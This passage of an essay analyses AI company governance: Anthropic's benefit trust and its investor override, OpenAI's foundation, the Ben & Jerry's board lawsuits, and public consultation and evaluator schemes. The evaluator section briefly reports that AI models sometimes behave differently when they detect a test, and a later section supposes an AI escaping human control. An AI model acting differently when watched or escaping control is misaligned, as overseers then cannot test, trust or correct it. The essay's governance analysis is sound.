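Under the trust agreement, Anthropic can enforce the trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. Anthropic has not disclosed either threshold. Stein-Perlman found this provision in the account by the trust's lawyers and commented that he didn't know what it meant.

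So the company can sue the trustees who are supposed to oversee it. The trust's purposes also include shareholders' financial interests, according to Fried and Reiter. If the trustees chose directors who delayed a profitable model, shareholders could argue that the trustees had ignored part of their job. The people with standing to sue would have the least reason to do so if the trustees approved everything management wanted.

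The trust probably cannot sue Anthropic's directors over how they balance profit and mission, because it owns a single share with no claim on profits, far short of either threshold for suing. This matters little while the trustees can replace those directors. OpenAI's foundation owns more than a fifth of its company, easily enough to sue, but most of the people deciding whether to sue would be among the defendants.

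A charity's beneficiaries usually can't sue to enforce its obligations, but an attorney general can sue on their behalf without owning any shares. OpenAI's foundation is a charity, so it is subject to this supervision. Anthropic's trust ordinarily is not, because it is a noncharitable purpose trust.

Fried and Reiter doubt that attorneys general have the will, the means or the political clout to police OpenAI well. They cite the law professor Roberto Tallarita, who considers these officials too busy and understaffed for the job. That concern is fair for routine supervision, but attorneys general helped stop both the .org sale and OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control, so they can make a difference in a large public dispute. Nobody at Anthropic has a duty like theirs to represent the public.

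### Ben & Jerry's goes to court

Few guardian bodies have sued the company they were supposed to restrain, but the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, did so twice.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to make an eleven-member board responsible for the company's social mission and brand. Unilever appointed two members, and the other nine were independent directors who chose their own successors. The board could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably judged harmful to the brand's integrity. Unilever controlled the finances and operations and appointed the chief executive. If Unilever broke the agreement, Ben & Jerry's could ask a court for an injunction.

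The two sides kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. In 2008 the board objected to a plan to close a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, and according to the board, Unilever gave way.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the license of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The board wanted to end sales in the occupied Palestinian territories, and Unilever objected. Several US states sold their Unilever shares, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by permanently giving him the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

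The board sued on July 5, after the deal had closed. A federal judge refused an injunction the next month because the board had not shown irreparable harm. In December the two sides settled. Unilever agreed to give $5 million over two years to human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It also agreed to buy ingredients from a Palestinian almond collective, and later committed to spending at least $2 million a year for at least ten years.

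The settlement led to more disputes. An arbitrator upheld Unilever's refusal to fund the first two groups Mittal chose. In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked donations, withheld the almond money and censored its posts, all of which Unilever denied.

In 2025, Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years and applied the limit to past service, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned because they refused to sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January 2026, only the parent company's two appointees were left. Magnum said it would appoint a new independent chair, who would choose the other directors. The former directors asked the court to let them challenge the bylaw changes, and their lawsuit was still pending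 in May.

The board won real concessions through the contract, but the courts moved more slowly than the parent company. Zinger had his rights before the first lawsuit began, and Magnum's changes emptied the board before any judge had decided whether they were legal. The right to sue is much more useful to a guardian body if its members stay in office, with money for lawyers, until the case ends.

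### Does an investor override help?

Fried and Reiter use this history to judge OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics usually expect mission guardians to do too little, because investors, founders and staff with stock all push for profit. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians answerable only to themselves can also do too much, harming investors and defeating their own mission. They think this happened at Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and at OpenAI in 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman.

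Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic safer because a large enough majority of shareholders can end its trust. Trustees who know this will avoid anything extreme enough to unite the shareholders against them. Fried and Reiter doubt that shareholders would use this power if humanity were really at risk, partly because they would fear public criticism or government intervention.

"Safer" in this argument mostly means safer for investors. Fried and Reiter say they do not know whether OpenAI's insulated guardians are good for society, and they accept that the override makes Anthropic's trustees more likely to do too little. The hardest case would be a disagreement between trustees and shareholders about whether a model is dangerous, because shareholders who sincerely thought the trustees were exaggerating would feel entitled to remove them.

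Ben & Jerry's is also weak evidence for an override. Unilever owned all the shares, so an override would have let it dismiss the independent directors at any time, including in 2008 over the Waterbury plant. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) draws almost the opposite lesson from the company's troubles and blames an unchecked parent whose motives differed from its subsidiary's. Both readings are partly right. The directors started a dispute they were in a weak position to win, but they lost because Unilever controlled the assets and could give them away.

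The boycott was clearly costly to Unilever, but the harm is hard to measure because the company had other problems. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in value within a very short period, but also that it released disappointing results at about the same time. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in their paper. Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022, after a failed attempt to buy a business from the drugmaker GSK. Van den Hoek (2025) writes in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* that Unilever presented the ice cream separation as part of a wider growth plan.

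The OpenAI case does not show much need for an override either. Investors had no legal power to remove the board in 2023, yet Altman returned within days of being fired because the staff threatened to leave.

The biggest problem with Fried and Reiter's argument is that Anthropic has changed since they published it in May 2026. They expected a stock market listing to dilute the co-founders' votes, making it harder for them to block the override. Instead, the listing gave the co-founders a majority of general votes, so outside investors may no longer be able to use the override without the co-founders' support.

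Two of those co-founders are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The override was meant to protect investors from reckless trustees, but it may now mostly protect managers from determined ones. Anthropic could fix this by leaving the co-founders' special share out of the count. Fried told Gioino that other companies might copy the structure if it worked for 10 or 15 years, but its new form has existed for less than a month.

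### Employee votes and public consultations

ICANN's community can vote down a budget. The closest equivalent at Anthropic is the employees' special shares, which let them vote on limited matters. Employees understand the technology and may notice a problem long before a trustee does, but as insiders they cannot represent the public.

Both companies have also tried asking the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, the list of principles used to train a model. Participants voted online on one another's proposals and could add their own, producing 1,127 statements and more than 38,000 votes. About half of the ideas in the public constitution matched those in the one Anthropic had written for Claude. Anthropic trained a small model on the public version and found it about as capable as one trained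 on the company's version, and less biased in tests covering nine social categories.

The experiment showed that ordinary people can write principles a company can use. Anthropic still kept its own constitution for Claude, though in 2024 it added a principle on disability from the public version.

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to help set rules for AI. Nearly 1,000 teams and individuals had applied. OpenAI then set up a team to continue the work, and in 2025 it surveyed about 1,000 people around the world and made some changes to its published rules for model behavior.

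In each of these projects the company chose the questions, the participants and which answers to adopt, so the projects are useful research but don't bind anyone. They were also far smaller than the online election that ICANN held in 2000 and then abandoned.

An AI company could reply that it has no clear group of people to give a vote to. ICANN could build its community from organizations that already ran parts of the domain name system. AI affects customers, workers who may lose their jobs, artists, people living near data centers and many others who have never used a chatbot. Giving only customers a vote would leave out most of these people, and a well-organized campaign could capture an open online vote.

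This is a good objection to elections but a much weaker one to appeals. The Oversight Board didn't have to define a global electorate before it let users challenge a decision, and ICANN's review process requires only that the person bringing a case has been harmed. An AI company could let people appeal when it closes their account or when its model repeatedly makes false claims about them. It could also publish reasons for its safety decisions without deciding who represents humanity.

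### Independent evaluators

Gadinis suggests another way to hold a company to its promises, without an electorate. He argues that a company earns trust by choosing its own rules, applying them openly and monitoring whether it has kept them. He thinks Anthropic does the first two well but remains vulnerable on monitoring. He points out that insiders in scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022 knew about the problems well before outsiders did.

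AI makes these promises harder to enforce. Anthropic has warned investors that its models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test and that its monitoring does not cover every deployment. Claude also writes most of the company's code, so Anthropic may come to understand less about how its own systems work. According to Gadinis, the company is working to develop an evaluator.

An evaluator could help almost everyone who already has some power over the company. Trustees would know more about the directors they elect, shareholders would have evidence for a lawsuit, and regulators could ask better questions. But an evaluator that checks a company against its own rules cannot stop it from loosening them. Fried and Reiter cite a February 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic had loosened its rules. The company had previously paused work on models it might classify as dangerous,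 but said it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a model at least as good.

The terms of the evaluator's appointment would matter as much as its skill. If Anthropic chose it, paid it, could dismiss it and could keep its findings private, the public would again be relying on the company's word. The evaluator would be far more valuable if it could publish without permission, as DeepMind Health's reviewers could, and if Anthropic had to give it a new role or appoint a successor whenever the company reorganized the work under review.

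## Why did AI companies choose weaker limits?

Anthropic's co-founders seem to have wanted protection from shareholders without giving the trustees the final say. OpenAI kept stronger limits mainly because two attorneys general insisted on them. Investors probably influenced both companies, but their demands cannot fully explain the companies' choices, because investors have bought so many shares without control.

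The companies have explained some of their choices themselves. Lawyers, journalists and critics have had to infer the other motives.

### Investors who want a way out

An investor who puts a billion dollars into an AI company runs the risk that its guardians might refuse to release its best product. If nobody can dismiss the guardians, the investor could lose the money and have no lawful remedy. Jesse Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's structure is workable because a large majority of investors can end the trust. On this view, Anthropic accepted this override because it needed funding. Anthropic said instead that the trust was an experiment it might need to fix.

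Investors got other protections. According to loops, earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required approval for certain matters from either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by holders of preferred stock. Three directors out of five is 60%, and four out of seven is 57%, so the trust's directors could not have approved those matters alone on a board of either size. The 61% threshold is just high enough to prevent this on a five-seat board, and may have been chosen for that reason. The matters were listed in a secret agreement.

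But investors do not always insist on control. Amazon and Google put billions of dollars into Anthropic for shares without a general vote, and in November 2026 the public bought shares that the co-founders can always outvote. According to Jay Ritter's figures, which Lichtenberg cites, 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Big investors have opposed such structures for years, but they have often done well from them. Since 1980, newly listed technology companies with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. These figures don't prove that founder control helps, because the most promising companies may have been able to demand more control.

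Founder control also worries investors less than trustee control, because founders usually own a lot of stock. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported before the listing, each of Anthropic's seven controlling co-founders would still own roughly $4 billion in stock after giving away the equity they have pledged. The trustees own no stock, so they would lose nothing directly if they sacrificed investors' money.

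Foundations or trusts do control some large listed companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drugmaker that sells Ozempic, and the Hershey Trust controls the chocolate company. Fried and Reiter argue that these cases are different because the missions of the foundation and the trust fit closely with what investors want. The Hershey Trust, for example, supports a school, so its trustees have good reason to want the company to make money. Mission-driven organizations also control Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, but those companies have no outside investors who might object.

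Novo Nordisk and Hershey therefore show that investors will accept control by a foundation, but not that they will accept a foundation that might stop a profitable product. OpenAI is a better test of that because its foundation can block a release as well as fund grants, as Novo Nordisk's does. Investors put $122 billion into OpenAI in March 2026, five months after the restructuring confirmed this power, even though they cannot dismiss the foundation's directors. They may have assumed that a foundation run mostly by the company's own directors would rarely block a release. If so, they had less need of an override because the overlap between the two boards already gave them some of the protection it would provide.

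### Founders who trust themselves

In a draft prospectus, Anthropic called its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which reprints a Reuters story. Anthropic also warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt the share price.

The company cited its decision not to build image and video generators as evidence of restraint, saying it wanted to use its computing power for research and safety. It gave up potential sales, but a company short of computing power might have made the same choice for ordinary business reasons. The founders' shared history is probably better evidence. All seven left OpenAI in 2020 and have stayed together since, so outsiders can judge them on a longer record at Anthropic than any current trustee has.

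The extra votes for Anthropic's founders were reportedly meant to protect them from shareholders. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, in The Information, cites two people familiar with the plan who said it would help insulate the founders from outside pressure. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. The timing is consistent with that motive, since the IPO was about to bring in thousands of new shareholders who had not joined for the company's mission.

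But this motive does not explain why the founders received the votes. Giving the 50.1% share to the trust would have protected the mission from shareholders just as well. Anthropic instead gave it to a group that includes the chief executive and the president, whom the trustees are supposed to hold to the mission. That suggests the founders trust themselves more than they trust the trustees, although Anthropic has not said so. A more generous explanation is that nobody could have checked a trust that held both sets of votes.

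The founders let people they cannot dismiss choose most of the board, so they do not distrust all outsiders. They seem most wary of shareholders, and they planned safeguards that would outlast the founders themselves. KSL reports that once the founders' special share has gone, the board will divide into three groups that serve three-year terms, which makes it harder for shareholders to replace the directors quickly. Anthropic also used an exemption from Nasdaq's independence rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board's nominating and governance committee, which trustees must notify before they elect a new trustee.

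Meta shows the risk of letting a founder ignore everyone else. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the issue, according to Ya Libnan. Anthropic has reduced this risk by dividing control among seven people, but they are friends who have worked together for years and may have the same blind spots.

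### The lesson of November 2023

After OpenAI's directors suddenly dismissed Sam Altman and then lost their own seats, other companies had an obvious reason to avoid giving guardians that kind of power. But the dismissal cannot explain Anthropic's override, which Anthropic had included from the start. Morley and colleagues published their account of the trust on October 28, 2023, twenty days before the dismissal.

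The Ben & Jerry's dispute of 2021 came early enough to influence Anthropic's design. Fried and Reiter think the risk it revealed can explain why Anthropic wanted a way to remove its guardians. That is their inference, and Anthropic's founders could have seen the danger without the dispute, because they had worked at OpenAI under a board that nobody could remove.

The crisis is a more plausible explanation for later decisions. Ilya Sutskever was one of the directors who dismissed Altman, and Mira Murati briefly replaced him as chief executive. Both later left to start AI companies, and Gioino notes that neither gave their new company a guardian body. They had seen from the inside how badly it went when the directors used their power. But they may also have wanted to keep control, as most founders do, so their choices are weak evidence of which motive mattered.

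If companies were worried about sudden action, they could have copied ICANN's 70-day recall process, which includes a public forum. Anthropic instead made it possible to overrule its trustees but did little to make them act more carefully.

### Nobody could make them

ICANN's board accepted the community's power to dismiss it because the board needed the community's agreement to end American supervision. Nobody had similar leverage over Anthropic. The company needed investors, skilled staff and suppliers of computing power, but none of them had much reason to demand an appeals process for the public.

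Anthropic had to deal with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it could sell shares to the public. The commission mainly polices what companies disclose to investors, and it does not decide whether a trust like Anthropic's is strong enough to protect humanity. Anthropic's prospectus included the standard notice that the commission had neither approved nor disapproved its shares.

OpenAI is the partial exception because it needed two attorneys general not to oppose its restructuring. It is also the company with published conditions that a public official can go to court to enforce. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offers stronger protections than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

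Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's only free choice was to start as a nonprofit. After that, the company had to adapt its structure whenever it needed money, and nobody ever decided that the result was the best one possible. By contrast, Anthropic's founders "could have chosen whatever structure they wanted".

Outside pressure is therefore a good explanation for the difference between the two companies, although neither has given it as a reason. It also helps explain who got what. ICANN's stakeholder groups took part in the negotiations over ICANN and got votes. The attorneys general negotiated advance notice, regular meetings and a stronger foundation. ChatGPT's users had no part in that negotiation and still have no way to appeal.

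But companies sometimes offer more than anyone can force them to. Meta let users appeal its decisions and published the Oversight Board's charter without a legal order. Heavy public criticism put pressure on Meta, but the critics could not have stopped it from doing business. Anthropic also set up its trust voluntarily. A lack of outside leverage made it possible for AI companies to leave out appeals, but it doesn't explain why they wanted to.

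### Speed and secrecy

An AI company could reasonably say that ICANN's procedures are too risky for it. If it held a 70-day consultation before a release, a rival might launch a better model before the consultation ended. Revenue is growing so fast that Mowshowitz called Anthropic's 45% increase during the third quarter of 2026 poor. Explaining why the company was holding back a model could also show criminals what the model can do or help competitors copy it.

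Anthropic has made part of this argument itself. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, the company claims that its business will lose to rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. He also concludes that Anthropic will let evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Fried prefers Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's, but he warned that having to persuade the trust or its directors could "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business.

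Fried and Reiter add that guardians at one or two companies may do little good for society, because "unguarded" rivals will take any profitable opportunity that the guarded companies give up. A company with strong limits therefore bears the full burden of its caution, while the public gets only some of the benefit. Each company can also point to the others as its reason for doing less.

Competition is a good reason not to hold a public hearing before every release, but it does little to justify keeping Anthropic's trust agreement secret, since publishing it would not delay any model. OpenAI's safety committee could also explain a delayed release several months afterward, leaving out the dangerous details. Aprill gave Stokel-Walker a simpler explanation for why outsiders know so little about these companies: "they're not required to make very much public".

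### Weakness by accident

Some limits may be weak by accident. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman noted that the trust has to be able to act against people with enormous financial incentives. That is so hard to arrange that a badly drafted agreement could unintentionally leave the trustees powerless in practice.

The chief executive's power to break ties on Anthropic's board may be this kind of accident. The drafters may not have considered how much that power would matter if the trustees left one of their seats empty, as they did in 2026. The founders' special share is much less likely to be an accident, because Anthropic created it three years later, with experienced lawyers and after plenty of public criticism of the trust.

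### The case for limits that can be undone

The best defense of Anthropic's approach is that nobody knows how to choose reliable guardians for AI. Fried and Reiter point out that a company can reward people for pursuing profit but has no similar way to reward trustees for benefiting humanity. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for this job is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

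The company takes the same risk again every time a trustee leaves. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's lasted about twenty years before it broke down in public. Even if Anthropic's founders chose the first five trustees carefully, they cannot know who will hold those seats in 2045. People with money or political aims could also try to win over a small group that chooses its own successors. If they succeeded, a permanent trust would protect the wrong people.

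A fixed purpose can also become outdated. OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit before they knew how much money they would need, and the company spent years trying to work around that decision. A trust told in 2023 to block any model more capable than that year's best would by now have had to block nearly every model people use. According to KSL, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". It also planned for the possibility that the trust would lose its special share, in which case the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. But those provisions would be a poor replacement for the trust, since only shareholders could sue to enforce them.

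These are good arguments for being able to correct a guardian body, but they don't show that the people it restrains should have a deciding vote. ICANN can change even its most protected bylaws, but only with its community's consent. An AI company that feared stubborn trustees could let an independent arbitrator or a court approve changes the trustees refused. This would be slower than a shareholder vote, but it would not let the founders control their own supervision.

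The record of failures is also misleading. People easily notice when a board fires a chief executive or starts a boycott, but there may be no trace of a board's failure to stop a product it should have stopped. Investors can make such inaction more likely. Fried and Reiter cite the legal scholar Gad Weiss, who argues that investors who fund a start-up in stages can press it to give safety a lower priority.

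### Tallarita's doubts about corporate governance

Tallarita (2023) doubted that any arrangement inside a company could control the worst risks of AI. He wrote *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* less than three weeks after OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. Matteo Gatti explained the argument in a 2024 review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship.

Part of the argument is that guardians can control a company's shares and contracts, but its staff can still take their knowledge to a company with fewer restrictions. Microsoft, for example, was ready to hire Altman and his team, which would have been almost the same as buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders.

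Another reason is money. Tallarita expects that even if lawyers could write a contract that completely stopped a company from putting profit first, investors would prefer a rival with more ambiguous commitments. OpenAI raised $122 billion even though its foundation can block a release on safety grounds. This may still fit his view, because the exact limits of that power are secret and nine company directors sit on the foundation's board, so investors may have seen the commitment as ambiguous.

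Tallarita's most important point is that control is useful only if the people who hold it can still act. No contract can cover every future event, so companies decide in advance who will be in charge when something unexpected happens. But if an AI system had already escaped human control, the trustees' right to replace the directors would not help. He therefore wants governments to use "extraordinary legal controls" of the kind they apply to nuclear proliferation. Board Agenda quotes his view that new forms of corporate governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks".

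Irreversible mistakes are a serious problem for the defense of correctable limits. A company can learn from a trustee's mistake and amend the rules only if people can recover from it. The problem is no easier for supporters of strong guardians. Guardians could have every legal power they wanted and still act too late, or a rival could release the same kind of system.

Tallarita thinks good corporate governance can still help until governments act. He recommends directors who think differently from one another, spend enough time on the job and argue properly. This is sensible advice, but it leaves the choice of directors to the company.

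Gatti worries that corporate lawyers work for the managers and investors who pay them, so nobody represents society when those lawyers write a company's rules. He thinks it might be worth trying ideas such as letting the groups a company affects appoint directors, possibly with a veto over sensitive decisions, and giving some of those groups a right to sue. ICANN already has versions of both measures.
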